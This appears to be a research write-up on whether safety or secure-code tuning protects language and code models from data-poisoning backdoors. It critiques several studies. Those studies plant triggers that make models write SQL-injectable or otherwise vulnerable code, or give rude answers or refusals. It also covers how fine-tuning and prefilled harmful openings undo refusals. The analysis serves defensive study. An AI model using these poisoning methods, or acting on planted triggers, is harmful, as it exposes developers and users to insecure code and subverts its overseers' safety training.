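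If backdoors in code models work similarly, they fall somewhere between sharing one *b* and using two separate routes. Tuning that changes the shared final stage would weaken the backdoor, while tuning that changes only the earlier stages might not reach it. Kulumba and colleagues note that sharing makes it hard to disable the trigger without harming the model's normal work. This might be easier for security, because a developer wants to keep the model's ability to write French but doesn't need it to write injectable queries. However, the model still needs to paste values into strings for harmless purposes.

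### Is safety tuning only a few tokens deep?

Research on refusals gives another reason to doubt that safety tuning would protect a model against poisoning. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety tuning mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which they call shallow safety alignment. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-tuned model from Meta, on 330 harmful requests, and 96% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The untuned base model gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but to only 2% when they made each answer start with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model already learns from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety tuning only has to teach it to begin one.

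This makes the protection easy to get around. When Qi and colleagues began the tuned model's answers with ten tokens of a harmful answer, the model went on to produce harmful content about half the time. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples also undid the safety training quickly, raising the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88% in six weight updates. The largest changes were in the opening tokens.

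They also planted a backdoor by training the model on 100 harmful requests with a trigger, paired with harmful answers, and 100 without the trigger, paired with refusals. The model then gave harmful answers to 91% of requests with the trigger and 8% of those without the trigger. When they trained on the same data but penalized changes to the first five tokens of the answer, the rate for triggered requests was 11%, so the opening tokens did matter for this backdoor.

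In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) suggest that tuning ends up shallow because the base model, after a few words of refusal, already predicts the rest confidently. Training then has little effect on those later tokens, because the gradient shrinks as it does in the toy model. Their proof assumes that later tokens become almost certain, but the probabilities they measured settled nearer to 0.5, so in practice the gradient shrinks without vanishing.

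Safety tuning can be made less shallow. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. Harmful continuations after a ten-token harmful opening dropped from 52% to 3%, but the model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that suppresses unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference tuning at positions 20 to 100 of an answer. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal state still indicates that an answer is harmful far into the answer, and inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn exposes this signal. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions against generalising from the studies it covers, which fit the idea of shallow alignment in selected models but do not show that post-training changes only style.

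### Do the findings on refusals carry over to secure code?

The point about the first few tokens mostly doesn't apply to code. A refusal usually shows in its opening words, but the safe and unsafe versions of the web shop's query are identical until a quotation mark near the end of the SQL text. No opening phrase ensures that the rest of a function will be secure, so secure-code tuning can't work by changing only the first few tokens.

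Penalizing changes to the first five tokens would probably do little against a code backdoor, because the secure and insecure answers can start with the same tokens. The attack by Tran and colleagues may be a partial exception, since their training answers begin with a short reasoning step that the developer never sees. But their attacker controls the training and would leave the penalty out.

Lyu and colleagues' explanation may carry over better. They give program code as a standard example of text in which the beginning largely determines the rest. If so, secure-code tuning would have most of its effect at the few tokens that could make a program either secure or insecure, such as that quotation mark. The tuning could then be narrow instead of shallow, changing the model's choice at those tokens mainly in the kinds of file used for tuning. A trigger that makes a file look unusual might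 restore the old choice. This is an extrapolation, because Lyu and colleagues' experiments were on refusals and harmful answers.

Fine-tuning undid refusals so quickly that anyone relying on secure-code tuning should probably worry too. In the toy model, poisoned examples push hardest against confident secure choices, wherever they come in the answer. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) cites work by Zhang and Wu which found that fine-tuning damages safety behaviour more readily than other abilities. We can't tell from any of this how many poisoned examples it would take to reverse a given amount of secure-code tuning.

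### Predictions that evidence can test

- Prior secure-code tuning should lower attack success when the poison budget is small, and the difference should disappear when it is large. Testing this takes several budgets on the same model with and without the tuning. If the tuned model stayed well below the other however much poison it received, the toy model would be wrong about the ceiling. One result from Souly and colleagues fits the prediction loosely: after fine-tuning on harmless examples, 20 poisoned examples no longer planted a backdoor, but 100 did.

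- Later tuning should work best when its data resemble triggered prompts. A fair test would use the same secure answers twice, once in files with the trigger's layout and once in files without it. Hao, Yang and Lin (2024), in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, describe earlier backdoors with a topic as the trigger as easy to remove if the later data include clean examples on that topic.

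- Later tuning on clean prompts should do less for a model that already writes secure code on clean prompts. Two backdoors with the same attack success rate but different clean-prompt rates should therefore respond differently to the same clean-up.

- Refusal training should give less protection than secure-code tuning when the triggered request is innocent. If heavy refusal training protected the database query just as well, that would point to some broader effect of safety tuning that the toy model leaves out.

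## Does heavier prior safety tuning lower attack success in code models?

The most direct claim that heavier safety tuning lowers attack success comes from Tran and colleagues, who published their attack at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They attribute their attack's weak result on SQL injection to Qwen2.5-Coder's alignment, and they write that Llama 3.3 was harder to backdoor than a DeepSeek model because Llama had more safety tuning. Their tables don't support the first explanation and contradict the second.

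### The experiment

The trigger is the layout that Yapf, an automatic Python formatter, gives to a file. The model's task is to fill in a missing function. Tran and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of files with Yapf's layout, where the answer is a vulnerable function, and files without it, where the answer is a secure one. They made a counterpart of the opposite kind for each example, so that the layout would be the most reliable clue to which answer to give. The original model was not very sensitive to formatting, so before this training they fine-tuned it on about 100,000 real Python files to make it more sensitive.

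They planted a separate backdoor for each of five weaknesses. A code model wrote most of the training examples. They had first tried real vulnerable code, scanning six million files with CodeQL and training on the ones it flagged, but the resulting model wrote code vulnerable to cross-site scripting only 2% of the time. Cross-site scripting means that a web page shows a visitor's text without neutralising it, so another visitor's browser may run it as a program. They attributed the low rate to the real files' low quality and lack of variety.

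They held back about 800 generated examples per weakness for testing. They also collected real files, with 170 to 618 relevant to each weakness and 1,000 general ones. The model wrote one answer per prompt, always choosing the most probable next token, and CodeQL checked the completed file.

These are the shares of vulnerable code that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct wrote on the generated test programs:

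| Weakness | Original, clean | Original, triggered | Poisoned, clean | Poisoned, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 1.6% | 1.9% | 3.2% | 94.9% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 29.3% | 15.7% | 12.8% | 87.6% |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 18.1% | 16.9% | 24.4% | 93.0% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 20.9% | 15.6% | 17.7% | 94.1% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 19.1% | 10.4% | 25.3% | 67.2% |

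Four of the five backdoors worked on 88% to 95% of triggered prompts, while the clean-prompt rates stayed fairly close to the original model's or fell. The trigger gap ranges from 42 points for SQL injection to 92 for input validation, with a mean of 71. Sampling error on any one of these rates is at most about five points, which is too small to explain the weaker result for SQL injection.

On real files, the results were less even:

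| Weakness | Relevant files: original, triggered | Relevant files: poisoned, clean | Relevant files: poisoned, triggered | General files: poisoned, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation | 3.4% | 5.8% | 90.9% | 46.8% |
| Path traversal | 3.5% | 5.4% | 64.8% | 29.8% |
| Command injection | 0.0% | 3.6% | 80.9% | 30.8% |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.3% | 9.5% | 95.2% | 83.2% |
| SQL injection | 4.2% | 1.1% | 35.3% | 1.0% |

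SQL injection is again the weakest attack, and the backdoor hardly worked on general files. In relevant files, however, about a third of triggered completions were vulnerable to SQL injection, compared with about 4% from the original model, so a programmer at the web shop from the earlier example would still have reason to worry.

### Did alignment protect Qwen2.5-Coder against SQL injection?

Tran and colleagues write that the low SQL-injection figure is "likely due to Qwen2.5-Coder's rigorous alignment". If so, the unpoisoned model should have been unusually good at avoiding injectable queries, but it wrote them for 19% of clean prompts, an unremarkable rate. It avoided improper input validation best, at under 2%, yet the backdoor for that weakness was the most successful of the five.

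The toy model's scores also show that something other than a low starting rate held back the SQL-injection backdoor. On triggered prompts, the poisoning raised the score by about 6.9 for input validation (from 1.9% to 94.9%) but by only 2.9 for SQL injection, which started at a higher rate (from 10.4% to 67.2%).

SQL injection was also the hardest of the five weaknesses to plant in every other model that Tran and colleagues poisoned. Its attack success rate was 72% in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, 72% in CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat (an older and smaller code model from Alibaba) and 28% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. On Qwen2.5-Coder, SQL injection had the lowest success rate with each of the five formatting styles they tried as triggers. When they replaced the formatting with a fixed phrase, a trigger from earlier research, its rate was again the lowest, at 28% compared with 70% to 91% for the other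 weaknesses.

Qwen2.5-Coder's attack success rate on SQL injection was about five points lower than Llama's and CodeQwen1.5's, so its own alignment could explain at most that much of a difference from those two models. Tran and colleagues set out to explain a shortfall of at least 20 points, which makes an explanation specific to Qwen2.5-Coder unlikely.

Neither Qwen2.5-Coder's clean-prompt rate nor the published account of its training suggests that Alibaba trained it hard against SQL injection, though the weakness is so well known that one might expect every developer to do so.

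The amount of poisoned data may be part of the reason. The SQL-injection training set was the smallest of the five, drawing on about 6,200 vulnerable generated programs, while the others drew on roughly 7,800 to 10,700. Size is probably not the full explanation, because input validation had the next fewest vulnerable programs and the best result.

SQL injection may also be harder to reproduce than cross-site scripting. A function vulnerable to SQL injection has to pass outside input to a database call, whereas cross-site scripting can need only a web function that returns a visitor's text. That would fit the results on general files, where the poisoned model introduced cross-site scripting 83% of the time and SQL injection 1%.

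The model also seems to have only partly learned the SQL-injection backdoor. When Tran and colleagues skipped the preliminary training on formatting, attack success on relevant real files fell from 35% to 21%, while for cross-site scripting it stayed at 95%. The SQL-injection model also lost 11.6 points on HumanEval, more than twice the loss of any other poisoned model, although there was no such contrast on MBPP, another set of Python problems. These results fit a backdoor that was difficult to train better than one that alignment blocked.

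Tran and colleagues also credit safety alignment for how rarely unpoisoned models wrote vulnerable code when asked to replace a function taken at random from a real file. A simpler explanation is that most such functions don't use a database, a file path or a web page, so these weaknesses can't occur in them. On generated programs built around such operations, Qwen2.5-Coder wrote code with the target weakness up to 29% of the time.

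Tran and colleagues conclude from the rise in SQL injection to 67% that "even strongly aligned models remain susceptible". The word "susceptible" is well supported, since all five backdoors worked on all four models, often with very large gaps. Llama 3.3, which probably had substantial refusal training, wrote vulnerable code on 95% of triggered prompts in the input-validation test. Ordinary post-training, including whatever refusal training Llama received, did not stop an attacker who controlled the fine-tuning and had thousands of poisoned examples.

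The description "strongly aligned" is harder to defend if it means trained to write secure code, because no documentation shows that any of the four models had such training. A model tuned with SafeCoder or ProSec might be equally easy to backdoor, but Tran and colleagues did not poison one.

### Llama 3.3 against DeepSeek

The second claim, which Tran and colleagues make in their appendix, is that the attack was less successful on Llama 3.3 than on the DeepSeek model because Llama was heavily tuned for safety in code generation. Their results table gives the following rates on generated test programs, with the triggered rate before the clean rate. The Qwen2.5-Coder column comes from their main experiment, and the last row is calculated from the others.

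| Weakness | Llama 3.3, 70B | DeepSeek distilled, 14B | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32B | CodeQwen1.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation | 95.4 / 4.0 | 82.5 / 9.1 | 94.9 / 3.2 | 97.6 / 2.8 |
| Path traversal | 89.8 / 13.1 | 75.8 / 9.5 | 87.6 / 12.8 | 85.8 / 13.2 |
| Command injection | 89.7 / 22.6 | 68.9 / 33.7 | 93.0 / 24.4 | 90.7 / 23.3 |
| Cross-site scripting | 93.1 / 14.3 | 67.8 / 13.6 | 94.1 / 17.7 | 85.8 / 23.8 |
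| SQL injection | 71.7 / 18.0 | 27.5 / 13.8 | 67.2 / 25.3 | 72.4 / 17.2 |
| Mean trigger gap | 73.5 | 48.6 | 70.7 | 70.4 |

Llama's attack success rate is 13 to 44 points higher than DeepSeek's in all five rows. This is the opposite of the claim in the text, and the differences are far too large to come from the choice of test prompts.

The averages in the text don't match the table either. The text gives a mean trigger gap of 60 points for Llama ("over 60" in the appendix) and 62.4 for DeepSeek, but the table's values average 73.5 and 48.6. Swapping the table's two columns would put Llama below DeepSeek, as in the text, but the averages still wouldn't match. Leaving out SQL injection, which is missing from some of the paper's other tables, gives averages of 78.5 and 57.3, which don't match the text in either order.

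The text may contain figures from an earlier draft. The same six authors have a manuscript under review at another conference, *Styled Attacks* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), which seems to be a version of the same work. Other summary figures also differ from the tables. The abstract reports a drop of less than 5% on HumanEval and MBPP for the input-validation model, but the table shows drops of 5.4 and 6.9 points. This explanation is only a guess, though, and ICML's page for the paper lists no correction.

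The claim about safety tuning fails whichever figures are right. If the table is correct, Llama, the model with supposedly heavier tuning, was easier to backdoor than DeepSeek. If the averages in the text are correct, Llama's gap was at most 2.4 points smaller than DeepSeek's, about the size of the sampling error. The claim would have the most support if the table's columns were swapped, because Llama would have been much harder to poison. But Tran and colleagues also trained Llama in a way that should have weakened its backdoor, which could explain the difference.

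### LoRA rank and other differences between the models

Tran and colleagues did not retrain all of each model's weights. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of the matrices in which the model stores them. For a matrix *W* with *m* rows and *n* columns, the corrected matrix is:

```
W' = W + s·B·A        B has m rows and r columns
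                      A has r rows and n columns
```

Here *s* is a fixed scaling factor and *r* is the rank. Training adjusts only *A* and *B*, which together contain *r*(*m* + *n*) numbers. An 8,000 × 8,000 matrix has 64 million entries, but its correction has 512,000 adjustable numbers at rank 32 and 64,000 at rank 4. A lower rank saves memory and limits how complicated a change training can make.

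Tran and colleagues usually used rank 32 in these experiments, but they used rank 4 for Llama because they were short of computing resources. They also stored each of Llama's weights in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, which cuts the storage for 70 billion weights from 140 gigabytes to 35 but reduces precision somewhat.

The effect of rank was measured on CodeQwen1.5, the smallest of the four models. On real files relevant to path traversal, the attack success rate rose from 53.5% at rank 4 to 64.3% at rank 32. This 11-point difference is larger than sampling error for the 441 files in that test. Higher ranks reportedly gave higher success for the other weaknesses and test sets too.

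Rank 4 should therefore have lowered Llama's attack success rate. In the table, Llama still scored well above DeepSeek, so training both at rank 32 would probably have widened the difference. If the table's columns are swapped, the low rank, rather than safety tuning, could explain part of Llama's lower score. The size of the effect on Llama is uncertain because a larger model has more and bigger matrices to correct, so rank 4 may be less limiting than it was for CodeQwen1.5.

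Size alone doesn't explain DeepSeek's low mean attack success rate of 65%. CodeQwen1.5 has half as many parameters, yet its rate was 86%, almost the same as Llama's 88% and Qwen2.5-Coder's 87%. DeepSeek is the one exception among the four models, so the rates don't show a steady trend with size.

The DeepSeek model tends to reason at length before it answers, which could have lowered its attack success because Tran and colleagues limited each answer to 512 tokens. If the poisoned model sometimes still reasoned at length, it would have run out of tokens before finishing the function, and an unfinished function usually contains no complete vulnerability. But cutting answers short should also have lowered its rates of vulnerable code on clean prompts, and those were about as high as Llama's. The model may instead have learned the trigger less precisely. For command injection, it wrote vulnerable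 code less often than Llama when the trigger was present and more often when it was absent.

Changing the trigger's design had nearly as large an effect as switching between these two models. When Tran and colleagues replaced Yapf's formatting style with any of four others on Qwen2.5-Coder, the mean trigger gap fell from 71 points to between 51 and 53, though the model's earlier safety tuning was the same. They mention no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the results would change if they poisoned the same model twice.

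It is also unclear how the models should be ranked by safety tuning. The appendix describes Llama, DeepSeek and CodeQwen1.5 all as extensively tuned for safety, "especially" Llama. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a test of 32 open models, gives some indirect support for placing Llama above DeepSeek. It found that distillation and other training after pretraining may systematically weaken safety alignment, but it measured whether models comply with harmful requests, not how securely they write code.

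Llama and DeepSeek differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether safety tuning makes a model easier or harder to backdoor, even if the ranking and the table are both right.

### Two models from the same family

The same experiments allow a somewhat better comparison, which Tran and colleagues do not make. Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeQwen1.5 come from the same developer, and both are code models. Tran and colleagues also report how often each wrote vulnerable code before the poisoning, for every weakness except SQL injection in CodeQwen1.5. On triggered prompts, the share of vulnerable code changed as follows:

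| Weakness | CodeQwen1.5: before, after | Qwen2.5-Coder: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation | 3.3%, 97.6% | 1.9%, 94.9% |
| Path traversal | 37.8%, 85.8% | 15.7%, 87.6% |
| Command injection | 34.0%, 90.7% | 16.9%, 93.0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 21.9%, 85.8% | 15.6%, 94.1% |

Before poisoning, Qwen2.5-Coder produced vulnerable code less often than CodeQwen1.5 in all four rows, averaging 13% against 24%. After poisoning, it produced vulnerable code more often than CodeQwen1.5 in three of the four rows, averaging 92% against 90%. Its lower initial rate gave it no visible protection against this amount of poison.

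This result matches the toy model's prediction for a large poison budget. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety tuning, because Qwen2.5-Coder is more than four times as large and its lower starting rate of insecure code may come from better coding ability. A larger model might also learn the trigger more easily, which could offset some resistance to the attack. Still, if avoiding insecure code before poisoning gave strong protection at this budget, the results would probably show some sign of it.

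### What a large poison budget can hide

Tran and colleagues poisoned about half of the training examples, using between 6,800 and 16,400 poisoned examples for each backdoor. Other research suggests that a code model can learn a backdoor from far fewer. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (2025), 20 poisoned examples among 454,451 were enough. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers How Bad Is It*, apparently a later version of the same study, gives the task as code summarization, writing a short description of what code does. A description is easier to corrupt than a working function with a particular weakness, and the triggers were different, so 20 examples might achieve nothing in the web shop's case, but the smallest number that Tran and colleagues used was about 340 times larger.

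If prior safety tuning raises the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs, these experiments could therefore easily have missed it. The SQL-injection backdoor might be an exception, since its attack success rate was still well below the others' and rose with more preparation. Only for this backdoor might a difference in the models' resistance to poisoning still be visible in these results, and Llama 3.3 and CodeQwen1.5 differed by less than a point on it.

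The backdoor failed completely in one run on CodeQwen1.5, but this does not show that the model resists poisoning. In that run, Tran and colleagues mixed the poisoned set with the 100,000 formatting examples instead of training on the two in turn. They attribute the failure to the imbalance between the two kinds of data. But the model's rates after this training were almost identical to the original model's. For path traversal on triggered prompts, for example, both were 37.8%. Fine-tuning on more than 100,000 examples would normally change at least a few answers, so a fault in the run could also explain the failure.

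The models always chose the most probable token, which may also hide a difference. A model that gives the insecure option a probability of 0.55 at the decisive point writes the same vulnerable line as one that gives it 0.99. If the models sampled tokens according to their probabilities, as chat assistants often do, the first would choose the secure option on 45% of attempts and the second on 1%. Safety tuning could therefore have made a model much less confident in the insecure line without changing the attack success rate.

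## Do other comparisons of less and more aligned models agree?

The best evidence that alignment makes a model harder to poison comes from text classification. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Instructions as Backdoors*, poisoned two versions of Llama 2 70B, a large general model from Meta. The base version had only gone through pretraining. The chat version had also gone through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Both versions have the same size, developer and pretraining, so this is a much cleaner comparison than the one between Llama 3.3 and a DeepSeek model. (These researchers are a different group from the Xu and colleagues who developed ProSec.)

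### Llama 2 before and after chat tuning

The models had to label short texts: whether a film review is positive, whether a forum post is hateful, and which emotion a tweet expresses. The trigger was a reworded task instruction. For film reviews, a request for an honest opinion replaced the usual question about whether the review is positive. Xu and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training examples (69 film reviews, 77 posts and 32 tweets). They changed only the instructions in these examples, so the poisoned film reviews were positive reviews with correct labels.

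The attack succeeded when the reworded instruction made the model give the attacker's chosen label to a text whose correct label was different. In the last two columns, the prompt also included two correctly labelled examples for each label.

| Task | Base | Chat | Base, with examples | Chat, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.5% | 76.3% | 48.6% | 42.2% |
| Hateful posts | 83.3% | 45.6% | 64.3% | 28.5% |
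| Emotion in tweets | 84.4% | 72.2% | 33.6% | 10.4% |

The chat version was harder to poison on all three tasks, by 12 to 38 percentage points, and it kept an advantage when prompts included examples. This result fits the toy model's prediction that prior tuning helps most when poison is scarce. But the comparison used only one poison budget, so it can't show whether the advantage would disappear with more poison.

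Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to RLHF, which they describe as a way to ensure safety. But chat tuning also teaches a model to follow instructions and be helpful, and this comparison can't show which part of the tuning was responsible. The comparison also leaves out the models' accuracy on clean prompts and their answers to the reworded instructions before poisoning, so the trigger gap can't be calculated.

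The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the 70B results don't include a measure of variation between runs. When the same group attacked a smaller model on the tweet task, the success rate varied by about five points across three runs. The 12-point difference on tweets could therefore be partly chance, but the 38-point difference on hateful posts is harder to dismiss as chance.

It isn't clear that safety tuning gave special protection on hateful posts, the one task about harmful content. The attack's success rate dropped a lot on this task, and safety tuning may explain why. It deals with hateful content, so it may have made the chat version's classification of hateful posts harder to change, and the backdoor had to make the model label harmless posts "hateful". But the drop stands out less when success rates are converted to the toy model's scores. Chat tuning lowered the score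 by 2.1 for film reviews, 1.8 for hateful posts and 0.7 for tweets. The film-review attack started so close to 100% that a big change in score changed the percentage less.

On two of the three tasks, adding a few examples to the prompt lowered the base version's rate more than chat tuning did. For a classifier, this defence would take far less work than another round of training.

### Would the same protection appear in code?

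The poisoned film reviews in this experiment have correct labels, so a model that understands a review can predict its label without using the trigger. In the toy model, the push from an example is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives the correct label. Suppose *p* is 0.60 for the base version and 0.95 for the chat version. The push is then 0.40 for the base version and 0.05 for the chat version, so the chat version, which is the better classifier, learns much less about the trigger.

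Unlike correctly labelled poison, poisoned code usually contains an injectable answer that a model with good secure-code tuning assigns a low probability to. Tuning that protects a model against correctly labelled poison might therefore do little against poison that contains insecure code.

This is only a possible explanation for the Llama 2 result, and another finding from the same paper counts against it. Xu and colleagues also poisoned FLAN-T5, a family of instruction-tuned models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. With equal numbers of poisoned examples, attacks usually succeeded more often on the two largest models than on the three smaller ones. The larger models were presumably better at reading reviews, so if the explanation were right, they should have learned less from the poison.

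The attacker's target is also much simpler in classification. A model can mislabel a film review with one word, whereas a vulnerable database function has to fit the surrounding program and still work. Xu and colleagues got a smaller Llama 2 model to produce fixed sentences on 93% to 96% of triggered prompts, so their attack isn't limited to labels. But repeating a fixed sentence is easier than writing a suitable vulnerability, and they say open-ended generation needs more study.

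Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and its chat tuning may be a poor guide to the tuning that newer models receive.

### What made code summarizers easier to poison

Comparing the same code model with and without safety tuning would be more informative, but *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* doesn't do this. It compares three small pretrained code models, CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, after fine-tuning each to summarize Java functions. The trigger was an extra line in the function, and the attack succeeded if the model gave the attacker's false description. The experiments vary the data, the training settings and how the model picks its words, but not the amount of alignment.

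The study's 20 poisoned examples planted at most a weak backdoor in models trained on the full dataset of 454,451 examples. The attack success rate ranged from 0% to 14%, depending on the model and the kind of trigger. The often-quoted figure of over 80% comes from one combination of model and trigger, with a dataset of 300,000 examples.

Results at such small budgets also vary widely. With one kind of trigger and 20 poisoned examples, CodeT5's attack success rate was 10% with 250,000 training examples, 52% with 300,000 and 14% with 454,451. More clean data should make the backdoor steadily weaker, so much of this variation is probably chance. Unless experimenters repeat it several times, a comparison of a base and a tuned model at a similar budget could easily show a 40-point difference unrelated to tuning.

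Batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each weight update, also had a large effect. With 10 poisoned examples among 10,000, average attack success fell from over 80% at a batch size of 1 to under 5% at a batch size of 32. PLBART hardly learned to summarize at the larger batch size, which may also explain why its backdoor failed. But CodeT5 and CodeT5+ still summarized nearly as well as at a batch size of 1. Anyone who trains a base model and a tuned model with different batch sizes could mistake this effect for a benefit of alignment.

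The choice of model mattered too. With 20 poisoned examples in datasets of 100,000 to 300,000, the backdoor never worked in PLBART, although it often worked in CodeT5 and CodeT5+. At 300,000 examples, triggers that CodeT5+ had written worked 49% of the time in CodeT5+ and under 2% in CodeT5. None of these models had chat or safety tuning, so factors other than such tuning can greatly affect how easily a model learns a backdoor.

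The same study gives some evidence about how random sampling would affect the code-style attack by Tran and colleagues, who always had the model choose its most probable next token. With only five poisoned examples, making CodeT5 choose tokens more randomly roughly halved the attack success rate for two kinds of trigger. With 50 or more, the rate stayed above 94% for every model. If this holds for vulnerable code, random sampling would reveal a tuned model's lower confidence only when there are few poisoned examples.

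### Do more capable models learn backdoors more easily?

Tuned models often perform better than untuned ones, and better performance could itself affect how easily they learn a backdoor. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) conclude that models with better results on clean data are more vulnerable, in *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*.

In one of their tasks, which resembles the web shop, the model reads a description and writes Python containing a database query. When the description contains the trigger, the poisoned model adds a condition that is always true, so a login check accepts any password. In another task, the model repairs faulty Java functions, and the poisoned model adds an endless loop. The clean score in the table is BLEU, which measures how much of the model's code matches a reference answer.

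| Model | Clean score, queries | Attack success, 16 poisoned examples | Clean score, repair | Attack success, about 47 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 60.6 | 1% | 72.2 | 61% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 63.0 | 2% | 72.5 | 71% |
| CodeGen | 73.9 | 45% | 69.3 | 89% |
| CodeT5 | 75.3 | 58% | 71.5 | 0% |
| CodeT5+ | 76.1 | 62% | 69.5 | 1% |

For database queries, the order exactly matches the one Yang and colleagues describe, and a similar task in Java gives nearly the same result. The pattern does not hold for code repair, where CodeGen had the lowest clean score and the highest attack success, while the attack failed almost completely on the two CodeT5 models. But with a different trigger and the same number of poisoned examples, the attack worked on 91% of CodeT5's triggered prompts.

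Even the result for queries is weaker evidence than a ranking of five models suggests. Two of the models are weak and three are strong, so most of the evidence comes from comparing these two groups, which differ in design as well as skill. Skill probably does matter when a model is too weak to write the query at all, because it can't write the malicious version either. But that doesn't mean a good coding model becomes easier to poison each time it improves.

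Yang and colleagues also propose a defence, a loss that weakens the push from answers the model considers unlikely. It mixes the model's probability with the training label and relies more on the label as training goes on. Leaving out a small smoothing term, the loss on a poisoned answer and the resulting push on the toy model's score are:

```
L = −ln(a·p + 1 − a)                        a = 0.99^epoch
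push = a·p·(1 − p) / (a·p + 1 − a)
```

By epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), *a* is about 0.82. The push is then 0.28 instead of 0.90 for a model that writes insecure code 10% of the time, and 0.04 instead of 0.99 for one that does so 1% of the time. Under this loss, a model that is more confident in secure code is harder to move, the reverse of ordinary training. Prior secure-code tuning might therefore be more useful when combined with this loss. That prediction comes from a toy model, but in every main test the loss by itself cut attack success to 0.05% or less, and clean scores dropped by less than four points.

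### Llama 2 and Qwen3

A comparison of newer models suggests the opposite about capability. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) fine-tuned four models on 52,000 general instructions and poisoned 20% of them. They planted two behaviours separately, rude answers and refusals to answer harmless questions, using four kinds of trigger for each. GPT-4o judged the answers to 218 test instructions. The attack success rates below are averages over the four triggers, calculated from their results.

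| Model | Correct answers after clean tuning | Attack success, rude answers | Attack success, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 39% | 56% | 66% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 58% | 90% | 87% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 80% | 60% | 41% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 90% | 70% | 63% |

Qwen3-8B is far more capable than Llama 2 7B, but its attack success rate was lower in seven of the eight combinations of trigger and behaviour. Kim and Lee suggest that the poisoned examples had less influence on Qwen3-8B because Alibaba pretrained it on about 36 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in developer, design and later tuning. It also isn't certain that both were chat-tuned before they were poisoned. The paper describes all four models as instruction-tuned, but its label "Llama2-7B" could refer to either the base or the chat release.

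Within the Qwen3 family, the larger model was easier to poison in six of the eight combinations. When the trigger was a single rare token, attacks on the smaller model succeeded only 7% and 8% of the time. Kim and Lee think the smaller model was poor at recognising subtle triggers. So capability seems to have at least two effects: a stronger model recognises the trigger more easily, but more pretraining may make a model's usual behaviour harder to change.

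These data also allow a test of safety tuning within each model, by comparing how easily rude answers and refusals can be planted. Safety tuning discourages rudeness, but a safety-tuned model can already refuse requests. If safety tuning made a model resist behaviour it had learned to avoid, rude answers should be harder to plant than refusals. In three of the four models, they were slightly or clearly easier. A large poison budget could hide some resistance, and the two behaviours may differ in difficulty for other reasons. Still, the result gives no sign that safety tuning strongly protects against the behaviour it targets.

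Kim and Lee developed their own defence, in which the developer plants extra, harmless triggers and then trains the model to ignore them. With four triggers, attack success fell below 4% in all the main tests. But with six triggers on Qwen3-1.7B, the attack that used a rare token to trigger rude answers succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 7% with no defence. Extra training against backdoors can evidently make a backdoor worse if it teaches the model to detect odd features in a prompt.

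### Can these data separate alignment from capability?

Llama 2 70B offers the best comparison because its base and chat versions share their pretraining. Chat tuning makes a model better at following instructions. If this skill made models more vulnerable to poisoning, as Xu and colleagues suggest for the larger FLAN-T5 models, the chat version should have been easier to poison than the base version. It was harder, so a simple rule that better models are more vulnerable can't explain the result.

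That leaves at least two explanations. Alignment may have given more protection than the extra skill took away, or the extra skill may have given the protection by making correctly labelled poison less informative. Clean accuracy for both versions, particularly before the poisoning, would help to decide between these explanations.

The other experiments can't separate the effect of alignment tuning from that of skill. In the main tests by Yang and colleagues, the models differed in skill, and alignment tuning played no part. Llama 2 and Qwen3 differ in nearly every respect, as do Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek.

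### A backdoor in five popular open models

In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a demonstration from the security company AISLE, Mada shows how reliable a backdoor in a recent code model can be. Mada reports poisoning five open models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with 8 to 117 billion parameters. Each model was meant to repair security bugs normally. When the file belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the model was also meant to add one harmless line that only printed a message.

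Each of the five models added the line on all 613 kernel prompts and none of the 328 others, and still repaired the bug every time. The original models never added it. According to Mada, training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics processor and cost about $30.

This account comes from AISLE, which sells a product for the problem it describes. The success rate may also overstate what an attacker could do with a real weakness, because the extra line was always the same and the model never had to write a vulnerability that suited the code. Most of the kernel prompts came from files absent from the training data, but there were only four of these files. The folder names alone may have been enough to identify the kernel.

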